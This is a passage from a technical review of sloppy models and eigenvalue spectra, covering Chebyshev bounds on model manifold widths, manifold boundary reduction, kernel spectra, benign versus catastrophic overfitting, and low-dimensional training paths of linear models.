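Quinn, Wilber and colleagues replaced the powers of x with *Chebyshev polynomials*, T_k(x) = cos(k·arccos x), which stay between −1 and 1 over the whole interval. The model now has to be analytic (smooth in a strict sense) only inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. Let ρ be the sum of the ellipse's semi-axes. If the predictions stay below M inside the ellipse for every parameter setting, the k-th Chebyshev coefficient is at most 2M/ρ^k. For N predictions, the j-th width of the manifold is then at most about 4MN/ρ^(j−1), plus a truncation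 error that shrinks as 1/ρ^N. The function 1/(1 + 4x²) is infinite at ±i/2, so the ellipse must exclude those points. This allows ρ to be almost 0.5 + √1.25, or 1.62, and the widths still shrink geometrically.

The gain is also large for smoother models. If a model is analytic everywhere within a distance R of the interval, ρ can approach R + √(R² + 1). For R = 2 this is 4.24, so each width is less than a quarter of the previous one, instead of half. In the example above, with widths that start at 1, only four directions would be visible at an error of 0.01 and five at 0.001.

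Quinn, Wilber and colleagues tested the bounds on three very different models, each evaluated at 11 equally spaced points. They allowed only parameter settings that met the same smoothness condition, with C = 1 and R = 2.

| Model | Parameters | Sampled settings that met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 11 exponentials | 11 amplitudes and 11 rates | 42,000 |
| Speed of an enzyme reaction at different concentrations | 4 constants in a ratio of two quadratics | 24,000 |
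| Number of infected people in an epidemic | infection and recovery rates, population size, starting numbers | 20,000 |

All three model manifolds lie inside the same ellipsoid, but this was guaranteed because the researchers discarded every setting that broke the condition. The measured widths are more informative. They fall about as fast as the Chebyshev bound, by a factor of about 3.8 per direction.

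The condition is also fairly restrictive. With these constants, a single exponential that starts at 1 can fall by a factor of only about seven over the observation period. Faster decays need a larger C, which loosens the bound. Quinn and colleagues note in their review that models with very different time scales typically violate the smoothness assumptions, although the separation of time scales adds its own hierarchy.

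Quinn, Wilber and colleagues could not fully explain one result in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper. For 100 predictions and R = 2, the first 40 or so widths that they computed from the Taylor version shrink by a factor of about 4.2 from one to the next, which is the faster Chebyshev rate, and the rest shrink by a factor of only 2.

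### Kinks and additional inputs

Exponential decay depends on the model being analytic. If a function has a kink, as |x| does, or a kink in a higher derivative, as |x|³ and |x|⁵ do, its Chebyshev coefficients fall only as a power of k, and so do the bounds on the widths. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues suggest that such a shape should still be called a hyper-ribbon. But the number of visible directions then grows much faster as the data improve. If the widths fall as 1/j², for example, about 10 directions exceed an error of 0.01 and about 30 exceed 0.001. A power law can therefore come from a lack of smoothness in the model as well as from the data.

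Additional inputs weaken the bound too. With one input, each degree adds one new polynomial term. With two inputs, such as time and temperature, degree k adds k + 1 terms, all with the same limit on their coefficients. The widths therefore shrink in groups of one, two, three and so on, and the j-th width falls roughly as ρ^(−√(2j)). The Kronecker products in the section on measured spectra follow the same curve.

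Work on *kernels*, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs, leads to the same conclusion. Belkin (2018), in *Approximation beats concentration?*, proved that the matrix of similarities for a smooth kernel has nearly exponentially decaying eigenvalues whatever the data, though the constants depend on the number of input dimensions. *Spectral Properties of Infinitely Smooth Kernel Matrices in the Single Cluster Limit* (2024) shows that when the inputs lie close together, the eigenvalues form groups, and those in each group are smaller than those in the last by a factor of the square of the cluster's size. In the numerical tests of *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024), the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fell much faster than those of a rough one, and the decay was slower with 100 input dimensions.

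For images the bound is almost useless. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, which give one polynomial term of degree zero, 3,072 of degree one and about 4.7 million of degree two. Predictions for 50,000 images would reach only degree two, so the bound would fall by a factor of only R² from the first width to the last. The actual decay can be much faster because pixels do not vary independently, but the extra decay then comes from the data.

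### Widths and eigenvalues

The square root of an eigenvalue is the distance the predictions move for one unit step in the parameters, whereas the width is the full distance across the manifold. The two agree when a unit step crosses most of the manifold. With logarithmic parameters, a unit step multiplies a rate by about 2.7, and a few such steps are often enough to make that rate's term either constant or negligible.

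Transtrum and colleagues compared the manifold's widths with the square roots of the eigenvalues for an eight-dimensional model made of exponentials. Both ranged over about four powers of ten and followed each other closely. They also agreed for a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. In the PC12 signalling model, the widths were spaced in the same way as the square roots of the eigenvalues but were several powers of ten smaller. Transtrum and colleagues believe that typical starting points for this model lie near a corner of the manifold, close to its edges. A local spectrum may therefore give the correct rate of decay but greatly overestimate how far the predictions can move.

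Changing the parameters only relabels the points of the manifold, so it can alter the eigenvalues but not the widths. In the two-exponential example, measuring the sloppy combination in units 19 times as large makes the two eigenvalues equal at that point. The spectrum no longer looks sloppy, but the sheet of possible predictions is as long and narrow as before. *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) automates such changes by training a neural network to find new parameters in which the Fisher matrix is as close as possible to the identity everywhere. The ribbon then shows up as much smaller ranges for some of the new parameters than for others.

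### Edges of the manifold and simpler models

A hyper-ribbon is thin, so a path that sets out in a sloppy direction soon reaches an edge. At most edges, some parameters have gone to zero or infinity and the model has become simpler. The sheet for the two exponentials has three edges, each of which is a model with one parameter:

| What happens to the rates | Model on the edge |
|---|---|
| One rate falls to zero | 1 + exp(−kt) |
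| One rate grows without limit | exp(−kt) |
| The two rates become equal | 2·exp(−kt) |

The example with rates of 1 and 1.2 lies close to the third edge. The one-parameter model 2·exp(−1.095t) matches all three of its predictions to within about 0.002, a fifth of the assumed measurement error of 0.01, so such data could not distinguish the two models.

Transtrum and colleagues turned this observation into a procedure, the *manifold boundary approximation method*. It starts from a good fit and follows the straightest path across the manifold in the sloppiest direction until it reaches an edge. The modeller then identifies the parameters that have become extreme, works out the limiting equations, and continues from the resulting model, which has one fewer parameter. Repeating these steps reduced the signalling model from 48 parameters to 12.

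A typical limit involves several parameters at once. For example, the speed of an enzyme reaction is often kx/(1 + Kx), where x is the concentration. If k and K both grow without limit, the speed becomes the constant k/K, so only their ratio matters. If K goes to zero instead, the speed becomes kx. Both limits leave one parameter instead of two. Quinn and colleagues note in their review that many theories in physics are related by such limits. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is the limit of special relativity as the speed of light goes to infinity.

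A parameter can disappear from the model if the data cannot distinguish its true value from an extreme one, even when the true value is not extreme. For electrical generators, the review describes how slow disturbances lead to the simplified models that engineers already use, which leave out the fast processes. Disturbances lasting a few seconds lead to a different reduced model, which keeps a mixture of fast and slow processes. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) also found a hyper-ribbon in a power system model.

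The method still needs a person to recognize each limit. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) reports successful reductions of models with hundreds of parameters but describes the procedure as semi-automatic. The method fails if no slice through the manifold has an edge, and its paths may miss existing edges. Some useful simplifications are not at an edge. For example, if the coupling between two magnets can be positive or negative, the natural simpler model sets it to zero, in the middle of its range.

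### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

The theorem's bounds apply only to least-squares models. Quinn and colleagues measured similar hierarchies of widths in the Ising model and in a model of the cosmic background radiation, but the theorem does not cover these because they predict probabilities instead of single values. The theorem also requires a single limit on the size and smoothness of the predictions that holds for all parameter settings. Polynomials with unlimited coefficients don't meet this requirement. They are smooth, but they can pass through any set of points, so their manifold has no edges.

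Neural networks fail this requirement because their weights can grow. A single unit with the common activation function tanh computes tanh(wx), which becomes infinite at the imaginary input iπ/(2w). The larger the weight w, the closer this point comes to the interval, and the smaller the ellipse that the Chebyshev argument can use:

| Weight w | Largest possible ρ | Directions before the bound falls a hundredfold |
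|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 | about 4 |
| 10 | 1.17 | about 29 |
| 100 | 1.016 | about 293 |

As w grows, the unit approaches a step function, so no single value of ρ above 1 works for all weights. Limiting the weights restores the bound. Transtrum and colleagues tested a small network whose weights had a natural scale of one, and its manifold was ribbon-shaped.

A large network can fit random labels, so its model manifold fills the space of possible predictions, in regression as well as classification. The proof therefore cannot explain the narrow paths that networks follow in training. Mao and colleagues instead use linear models, which can be solved exactly, to work out how the data, the starting weights and the length of training shape these paths.

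## How the decay rate sets the number of directions a learner fits

When gradient descent trains a linear model, the error along each eigenvector of the data shrinks independently, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The spectrum therefore determines how many directions the model fits in a given time. Ridge penalties and noisy data limit this number in nearly the same way.

### Gradient descent, one direction at a time

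Let r be the vector of residuals on the n training examples, let K = XXᵀ/n, and let η be the step size. One step of gradient descent turns r into (I − ηK)r, which multiplies the component of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. After t steps the factor is (1 − ηλ)^t, close to exp(−ηλt) when ηλ is small, so that component falls by a factor of e in about 1/(ηλ) steps.

Suppose the largest eigenvalue and the step size η are both 1. After 1,000 steps, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 0.004% of its initial error, one with eigenvalue 0.001 keeps 37%, and one with eigenvalue 0.0001 keeps 90%. Stopping after t steps thus acts as a threshold on the eigenvalue at 1/(ηt), here 0.001. The model has fitted the directions with eigenvalues well above the threshold and has barely fitted those well below it.

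If the spectrum decays exponentially at rate c, each direction takes e^c times as many steps to fit as the one before. For c = 0.5 the factor is 1.65, so if the first direction takes one step, the 14th takes about 670 and the 28th about 730,000.

### Ridge penalties and noise as thresholds

Ridge regression adds the penalty (τ/2)|w|² to the loss. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss becomes ½λ(a − a*)² + ½τa², where a is the model's weight in that direction and a* is the weight that fits the data best. This loss is smallest when a is a fraction λ/(λ + τ) of a*.

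Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after 1/(ητ) steps gives similar shares:

| Eigenvalue | Share with ridge | Share with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10τ | 91% | almost 100% |
| τ | 50% | 63% |
| τ/10 | 9.1% | 9.5% |

Label noise makes some directions not worth fitting. If the noise has variance σ², n examples determine the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ only up to an error with variance σ²/(nλ). If the true weights have variance s², this error variance exceeds s² when λ is below σ²/(ns²). The threshold τ that minimizes the expected test error is exactly σ²/(ns²), and it is the same for every direction. When both variances are 1, it is 1/n, or 0.001 for a thousand examples and 0.000001 for a million.

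### Counting directions in two spectra

The smooth version of the effective dimension is the sum of the shares λ/(λ + τ). The table compares it with the plain count of eigenvalues for an exponential spectrum with c = 0.5 and a power-law spectrum with exponent 2, both starting at 1.

| Threshold τ | exp(−0.5(i − 1)): eigenvalues at or above τ | exp(−0.5(i − 1)): sum of shares | 1/i²: eigenvalues at or above τ | 1/i²: sum of shares |
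|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 14 | 14.3 | 31 | 49 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 28.1 | 1,000 | 1,570 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 42 | 41.9 | 31,622 | 49,700 |

The general formulas come from finding the position i where the eigenvalue equals τ. For λᵢ = exp(−c(i − 1)), this gives i − 1 = (1/c)·ln(1/τ), and the sum of shares is about half a direction more than (1/c)·ln(1/τ). For λᵢ = i^(−α), the position is i = τ^(−1/α). The sum of shares is (π/α)/sin(π/α) times that position, because many power-law directions lie just below the threshold and each contributes a partial share. This factor is 1.57 for α = 2 and 3.2 for α = 1.35.

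Lowering the threshold tenfold adds 2.3/c directions for an exponential spectrum with decay rate c, whatever the starting threshold, and multiplies the number of directions by 10^(1/α) for a power law with exponent α. When c is small, the number added can be large. In the tail that Yang and colleagues measured for an MNIST network, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of e every 2,545 positions, so each tenfold reduction of the threshold adds about 5,900 directions.

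### Why smooth kernels have steep spectra

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity k(x, x′) to each training input. Mao and colleagues point out that its residuals follow the same equation as those of a linear model, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n as the entries of K. The number of directions it fits can therefore be counted in the same way, and for inputs with only a few coordinates that number depends mainly on how smooth the kernel is.

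If the inputs lie on a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the eigenvectors are waves, and the eigenvalue of each wave is the strength of its frequency in the kernel. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/w²), is smooth, and its strength at frequency f falls as exp(−w²f²/4). The Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/w), has a sharp point at distance zero. Producing this point requires many high frequencies, so the kernel's strength falls more slowly, as 1/(1 + w²f²).

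We can count waves as we did for natural images, but with d input dimensions instead of two. A wave of frequency f then has a position i proportional to f^d, which gives the rates that *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) uses. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall as exp(−i^(2/d)), apart from constants, and those of the Laplace kernel as i^(−(d+1)/d).

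For the Gaussian kernel in d input dimensions, about (ln 1/τ)^(d/2) eigenvalues exceed a threshold τ. At τ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 14 eigenvalues for two dimensions and 500,000 for ten. A smooth kernel therefore has a near-exponential spectrum with few important directions only when the data have few dimensions.

Under suitable conditions, very wide neural networks train like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the *neural tangent kernel*. The ReLU activation function has a kink at zero, which makes the tangent kernel of a ReLU network rough. For inputs on a sphere, its spectrum decays at the same rate as the Laplace kernel's.

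If the number of input coordinates grows in proportion to the number of examples, smoothness matters much less. Mao cites a theorem that a kernel matrix built from inner products of the inputs is then close to the sum of a matrix with identical entries, a multiple of XXᵀ and a multiple of the identity. Apart from the constant part, its eigenvalues are approximately those of XXᵀ, rescaled, with the same small amount added to each. That added amount has a large effect on a learner that fits noisy labels exactly.

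### Missed signal and fitted noise

The formula for test error has to account for the random choice of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a compact version for kernel ridge regression. Let vᵢ be the target's coefficient along the i-th eigenfunction of the kernel, and let δ be the ridge penalty. The learner recovers a share Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of each coefficient on average, where the threshold κ solves

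ΣLᵢ + δ/κ = n.

The expected squared error on new, noisy labels is then

n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × (Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²).

The first sum is the signal the learner misses. The factor in front measures how much noise the learner fits. When n is much larger than ΣLᵢ², the error above the unavoidable σ² is close to the missed signal plus σ²ΣLᵢ²/n. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had already derived an equivalent formula using statistical physics. The derivations aren't rigorous, because they treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, but the formula agrees closely with experiments on real data.

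One part of the theory is exact. Simon and colleagues prove that, for every kernel, the shares over any complete set of perpendicular target functions sum to n when the ridge is zero and to less than n otherwise. In their example with ten points on a circle, the ten shares summed to the number of training points exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. A steep spectrum therefore concentrates the total on the leading directions but cannot increase it.

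Whether this concentration helps depends on the target. Suppose first that all the true weights have the same variance s², so the signal in each direction is proportional to its eigenvalue. At the best ridge penalty, the missed signal and the fitted noise in one direction add up to (σ²/n)·λ/(λ + τ). Summing over directions gives an error of σ²/n times the effective dimension.

With both variances equal to 1 and a thousand examples, this error is 0.014 for the exponential spectrum in the table and 0.049 for the power law. With a million examples, the errors are 0.000028 and 0.0016, about 510 and 31 times smaller, so faster decay is clearly better under these assumptions.

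### Targets in the small directions

The ranking can reverse if the target does not follow the spectrum. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and lies entirely along the 25th eigenvector. In the exponential spectrum with c = 0.5, that eigenvector's eigenvalue is 0.000006, and a learner with a threshold of 0.001 misses 99% of the signal. In the power-law spectrum the eigenvalue is 0.0016, and the same learner misses 15%. If the threshold is 1/n, lowering it to the 25th eigenvalue takes about 163,000 examples for the exponential spectrum and 625 for the power law.

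A common assumption is that the signal beyond the k-th direction falls as k^(−β). Fitting k directions then gives an error of about k^(−β) from missed signal plus about σ²k/n from fitted noise. This sum is smallest when k is proportional to n^(1/(1+β)), and the error then falls as n^(−β/(1+β)). Caponnetto and De Vito studied such convergence rates for kernel ridge regression in 2007. For a power-law spectrum with equal weight variances, β is α − 1, so the rate is n^(−(α−1)/α). With α = 2 this is n^(−1/2), which matches the 31-fold improvement above.

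The rate at which the error falls with more examples depends on how fast the signal falls, and the decay of the eigenvalues mainly affects how hard that rate is to achieve. Ridge regression on a power-law spectrum achieves it only if β is at most about 2α, because the penalty also shrinks the leading directions slightly. With β = 1 and a million examples, the best number of directions is about 1,000. In the 1/i² spectrum, the thousandth eigenvalue is 10⁻⁶, and gradient descent needs about a million steps to fit that direction. In the exponential spectrum with c = 0.5, the thousandth eigenvalue is about 10⁻²¹⁷, and the 16 digits of ordinary computer arithmetic are enough for only about 74 directions. A learner that stops at 74 misses about 1/74 of the signal instead of 1/1,000.

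### Scaling laws from a power-law spectrum

A *scaling law* is a relation in which the error falls as a power of the amount of data, training time or model size. A power-law spectrum is enough to produce all three. Take equal weight variances and λᵢ = i^(−α) with α above 1, and ignore noise except in the case of data:

| What grows | Error falls as | Reduction for a tenfold increase when α = 1.35 |
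|---|---|---|
| Examples n, with the best ridge | n^(−(α−1)/α) | 1.8 times |
| Training steps t | t^(−(α−1)/α) | 1.8 times |
| Directions p that the model can represent | p^(−(α−1)) | 2.2 times |

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu fitted the exponent 1.35 to CIFAR-10 pixels in 2026. The second row comes from the signal left after t steps, the sum of λᵢ·exp(−2ηλᵢt). The third row is the sum of the eigenvalues beyond position p.

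Under these laws, the two sources of error stay in balance when t grows as p^α. If computation is proportional to p times t, the error then falls as the computation to the power −(α−1)/(α+1). For α = 1.35, ten times the computation reduces the error by a factor of only 1.4.

An exponential spectrum also produces a power-law learning curve, with about 1/(2cηt) of the signal left after t steps, so such a curve is not evidence of a power-law spectrum. More generally, if the signal in each direction is proportional to λᵢ^q, the error falls as t^(−(q − 1/α)) for a power-law spectrum and as t^(−q) for an exponential one. An exponent of 0.26 could come from a power-law spectrum with α = 1.35 and q = 1, or from an exponential spectrum with q = 0.26. Varying the model size distinguishes the two cases better, because with an exponential spectrum the missed signal falls exponentially with the number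 of directions.

The formulas also fail when α is 1 or less, because the sum of the eigenvalues then grows without limit as more directions are added. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* reported a Gauss–Newton tail with an exponent of 0.96, just below 1. If such a spectrum kept decaying at that rate, the missed signal would depend on where the spectrum ends.

### Fitting noisy labels exactly

So far the learner has stopped at a threshold. Many neural networks train until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. In kernel regression, this corresponds to zero ridge. Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by what happens to the test error as the number of noisy examples grows. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the lowest possible value, *tempered* if it settles at a higher one, and *catastrophic* if it grows without limit (or, for classifiers, reaches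 the level of guessing). They obtained these limits from the formula above:

| Eigenvalues | Limit of the test error | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·(log i)^a), with a > 1 | σ² | benign |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | ασ² | tempered |
| i^(−log i) or faster decay | infinite | catastrophic |

Exponential decay belongs to the last row. With zero ridge the shares add up to n, so the noise factor n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) equals n/ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). The sum in the denominator measures how many directions the learner has fitted only partly. For a power law the sum is n/α, so the factor tends to α, which is the tempered limit. For an exponential spectrum the sum stays close to 1/c however large n is, so the factor grows as cn.

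With c = 0.5 and 100 examples, the test error is therefore about 50 times the noise variance. This number is approximate because the formula is accurate only when many eigenvalues lie close together. A slower exponential raises the test error less when there are few examples. The ratio of test error to noise variance is more exactly cn/(1 − exp(−cn)), which for c = 0.005 is 1.05 with 20 examples and 100 with 20,000.

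Fitting n noisy labels exactly takes at least n directions. If the spectrum is steep, the learner uses almost only the first n, like a regression with as many parameters as data points. It then needs huge weights in the directions with tiny eigenvalues, and these weights distort its predictions for new inputs. If the tail decays slowly, the learner can spread the noise over many directions that each hardly affect a new prediction.

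Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a precise version of this argument. For the tail beyond direction k, they define r_k as the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the largest of them, and R_k as the square of that sum divided by the sum of their squares. Let k* be the first k at which r_k exceeds a fixed multiple of n. If k* is small compared with n, the error from fitted noise is, up to constant factors, σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*). Otherwise this error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

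For an exponential spectrum, r_k equals 1/(1 − e^(−c)) at every k. With c = 0.5 this is about 2.5, so r_k never reaches a multiple of n and the overfitting cannot be benign. For a power law, r_k is about k/(α − 1), which reaches n only when k is a sizeable fraction of n. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues are k^(−α) times a power of 1/ln(k + 1), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and the power is greater than 1, which means the eigenvalues must decay just fast enough to have a finite sum.

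Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, turned the ratio k/r_k into a general test of how harmful overfitting is. For a fixed spectrum, overfitting is benign if the ratio tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For every target function, the noise factor is an upper bound on the ratio of the exact fit's error to the error of the best ridge fit on the same data. This result still relies on the non-rigorous formula.

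Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, proved their bounds without the formula, replacing the eigenfunctions with independent random variables that rarely take extreme values but need not be Gaussian. The test error stays between two constants under power-law decay but grows at least in proportion to n under exponential decay. They also found that overfitting can behave differently when the features depend on one another, as the eigenfunctions of a real kernel do.

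### Does faster decay improve the risk?

A larger decay rate c lowers only the signal part of the excess risk bound that Bartlett and colleagues give for regression, although Mao writes in his dissertation that it roughly means a better excess risk. The signal part depends on r₀/n, and for an exponential spectrum r₀ falls from 10.5 at c = 0.1 to 2.5 at c = 0.5. The noise part does not become small at any decay rate, and by the formula of Simon and colleagues it grows with c.

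The two example spectra show how much the answer depends on the noise and on when the learner stops. The table gives the error above the unavoidable noise for a thousand examples and a weight variance of 1.

| Labels and training | exp(−0.5(i − 1)) | 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, exact fit | practically 0 | 0.0025 |
| Noise variance 1, best ridge | 0.014 | 0.049 |
| Noise variance 1, exact fit | about 500 | about 1 |

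The steeper spectrum gives a lower error in the first two rows and a much higher error in the third. For an exact fit, its error is higher once the noise variance exceeds about 0.000005. Mao supports the claim with an experiment in which networks that fitted their training data perfectly had a lower validation error when the input spectrum decayed faster. A second network supplied noiseless labels, so the experiment corresponds to the first row and doesn't test the third.

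### Flat floors and early stopping

Overfitting can be benign even with a steep spectrum if a small constant is added to every eigenvalue. Bartlett and colleagues analyse this case for exponentially decaying eigenvalues in p directions. They show that overfitting is benign if p grows faster than the sample size n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n.

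For example, suppose the exponential spectrum has c = 0.5, the learner has a thousand examples, and we add a floor of 0.0001 to the variance in each of 100,000 directions. The bound of Zhou and colleagues then limits the noise factor to about 1.03. Without the floor, it would be about 500. The added directions absorb the noise almost evenly. They also act like a ridge penalty with a threshold of 0.01, which is their total variance of 10 divided by the thousand examples. The learner therefore fits only about ten of the original directions.

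High-dimensional kernels can produce flat stretches in the eigenvalue spectrum on their own. Zhou and colleagues consider kernels that depend only on inner products, with inputs drawn uniformly from the binary strings of length d. The eigenvalues come in blocks, one for each polynomial degree, and are equal within each block. With d = 1,000, there are 1,000 directions of degree one and 499,500 of degree two. If the number of examples is d^1.5, or about 31,600, the learner can fit the first block and spread the noise over the second. Their bound then limits the error of an exact fit to about 14% above that of the best ridge regression.

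For kernels in a fixed number of dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues confirmed the predicted types of overfitting in experiments with pure-noise labels and inputs on a sphere. Overfitting was benign for the Gaussian kernel with a ridge, tempered for the Laplace kernel without a ridge, and catastrophic for the Gaussian kernel without a ridge. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's error began to diverge only at larger sample sizes, as expected if its spectrum decays more slowly there.

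In their experiments, deep networks showed tempered overfitting when trained until they fitted every label. One was a ResNet trained to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some of the training labels flipped. As the training set grew, its test error levelled off above zero, at a higher level when more labels were flipped. This is consistent with the power-law tangent kernels of ReLU networks, although the theorem does not cover networks of this kind.

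Early stopping at the best moment brought ResNets close to zero error on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, despite the flipped labels. In a simpler test, a small network had to learn a constant function from noisy values. Its test error fell almost to the lowest possible level early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise.

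## When the training paths of linear models stay low-dimensional

The spectrum of the data determines how many directions a single linear model fits in a given time. In 2025 Mao and colleagues studied many linear models that learn the same task by gradient descent, each starting from its own random weights. They asked how many dimensions of prediction space the models' training paths take up together. They wanted to explain why the 2,296 deep networks in their earlier PNAS study had passed through such a narrow set of predictions.

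### Three parts of the covariance matrix

The theory assumes that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix K = XXᵀ/n decay exactly exponentially, with λᵢ = exp(−c(i − 1)). The inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, so the model can fit every target. The targets are a noiseless linear function of the inputs. The true weights and the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, with variances s² and s₀² respectively. The step size η is below 1/λ₁ = 1.

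As in the previous section, each gradient step multiplies the residuals by D = I − ηK. Expressing predictions and targets in units of √n shortens the formulas. A model's initial residual is then its random initial prediction, which has covariance s₀²K, minus the target vector y.

Now take the residuals of all the models at every step and run ordinary PCA on them. For infinitely many models trained for T steps, T times the covariance matrix is

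Σ Dᵗ(s₀²K)Dᵗ + Σ Dᵗyyᵀ Dᵗ − T·M yyᵀ M.

Both sums run over the steps t = 0 to T − 1, and M is the average of Dᵗ over those steps. The first sum, the *start part*, comes from the random starting weights. The second sum, the *target part*, comes from the targets, which all the models share. The last term appears because PCA subtracts the mean of all the points, and it has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

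In the start part, a direction with eigenvalue λ begins with a spread of s₀²λ between the models, and this spread lasts for about 1/(2ηλ) steps. Every direction that the models have fitted therefore contributes about s₀²/(2η), whatever its λ. A direction that they have barely begun to fit keeps its spread for all T steps and contributes s₀²λT. So the eigenvalues of the start part are nearly equal up to position ln(2ηT)/c and then fall at the decay rate of the data.

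Mao and colleagues ignore the last term because subtracting it shifts the sorted list of eigenvalues by at most one place. They also estimate that it falls as 1/T², but this decline begins only after about 1/(ηλₙ) steps, when the models have fitted the slowest direction. With 50 examples, c = 0.2 and η close to 1, that takes 18,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, subtracting the term still removes about 30% of the variance of the target part, all of it in one dimension.

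### The first lemma

The target part describes a single path, the average over all the models. Its coordinate along the i-th eigenvector of K is proportional to (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ, a decaying exponential in time. As the first section showed, two exponentials with similar rates have nearly the same shape. All fifty exponentials are close to combinations of a few shapes, so the path stays close to a subspace with only a few dimensions, even though it has a component along all fifty eigenvectors.

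The proof makes this precise. Multiplying the target part by D on both sides moves every term of the sum one step forward. The result differs from the original only in the first and last terms, so the difference has rank two at most. A theorem by Beckermann and Townsend, which also covers the Vandermonde matrices of smooth models, then forces the eigenvalues to fall quickly. If gᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the target part, the first lemma is

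g₁₊₂ᵢ ≤ 4ρ^(−2i)·g₁, with ρ = exp(π²/(2 ln(8λ₁/λₙ − 4))).

For n = 50 and c = 0.2, the ratio λ₁/λₙ is e^9.8, or about 18,000. The logarithm in the formula is 11.88, so ρ is 1.515. With i = 5, the bound is 4 × 1.515^(−10), so the 11th eigenvalue is at most about 6% of the first, and the 21st is at most 0.1%.

In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the eigenvalues fell about twice as fast as the bound. The rank of two partly explains the gap. One unit of rank comes from the targets and the other from the errors that remain after T steps. Once training has removed those errors, the rank is one, and the theorem gives twice the decay rate.

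### Head and tail

The second lemma bounds the largest eigenvalue of the target part:

|y|² ≤ g₁ ≤ |y|²·Σ(1 − ηλₙ)²ᵗ, where |y|² is about s²Σλᵢ.

Mao and colleagues computed a case with 50 examples, c = 0.2, T = 50, s² = 2 and s₀² = 0.1. The eigenvalues sum to 5.5, so |y|² is about 11, although it varies by about 45% between draws of the true weights. By the lemma, g₁ then lies between 11 and about 550. If η is close to 1, no eigenvalue of the start part can exceed about 0.1. The largest eigenvalues of the combined spectrum therefore come from the targets, and its tail comes from the random starting weights.

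The third lemma joins the two parts. Let k* be the smaller of ln(2ηT)/(2c) and n/2. The i-th eigenvalue of the start and target parts together, divided by the largest, is at most

- 4ρ^(−(i−1)) + s₀²/(η|y|²) for positions up to 2k*;
- 4ρ^(−(k*−1)) + s₀²/(η|y|²) × min(1, 2ηTλⱼ), with j = i − k* + 1, for later positions.

Mao and colleagues compared this bound with eigenvalues computed directly. The bound reproduces the general shape of the spectrum, which drops steeply, levels off and then drops again, but it is not always tight. In the example, where k* is 11.5, the first line limits the 23rd eigenvalue to about 1% of the largest. The second line limits the 24th only to 6%, which adds nothing because the 24th can't be larger than the 23rd. The second line only helps when the starting weights are large enough for their term to outweigh 4ρ^(−(k*−1)).

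### Why sloppier data slow the decay

A larger c increases λ₁/λₙ, which brings ρ closer to 1. The bound on the target part therefore falls more slowly for sloppier data, by a factor of about exp(π²/(2cn)) per position. This is because sloppier data spread the directions' learning rates over a wider range, and exponentials with very different rates have different shapes. With sloppier data, the models also fit fewer directions in a given number of steps, which shortens the flat stretch of the start part. The table shows both effects for 50 examples and η close to 1.

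| Decay rate c | Bound on the 11th eigenvalue of the target part, relative to the first | Directions in the flat stretch of the start part after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | all 50 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 15 |

The first lemma holds for any training time, so it is pessimistic for short runs. Directions with eigenvalues far below 1/(ηT) have hardly begun to move, so their coordinates all stay nearly constant and have nearly the same shape over time. In a run of 1,000 steps, only a range of rates spanning a factor of about 1,000 matters, even if the eigenvalues span a far larger range. The slower decay at large c therefore appears mainly in long training runs.

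### The phase diagram

For many values of c, T and the ratio s/s₀, Mao and colleagues counted how many dimensions hold 95% of the variance of the training paths. Mao's dissertation gives the three ratios they plotted as 4.38, 1.32 and 0.33.

In each direction, the start part contributes s₀²λ times the sum of (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ over the steps, and the target part contributes on average s²λ times the same sum. Before the correction, the random starts therefore account for a share 1/(1 + (s/s₀)²) of the variance. This share depends only on the ratio s/s₀, not on the spectrum or the training time.

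| Ratio s/s₀ | Variance from the random starts | Dimensions of the paths |
|---|---|---|
| above about 9 | about 1% or less | fewer than three across the plotted range |
| 4.38 | 5% | few for most values of c and T |
| 1.32 | 36% | many when c is small, especially after long training |
| 0.33 | 90% | many over a larger region |

At a ratio of 4.38, the target part alone holds about 95% of the variance, the share required in the diagram. Below that ratio, reaching this share also takes some dimensions of the start part, possibly dozens.

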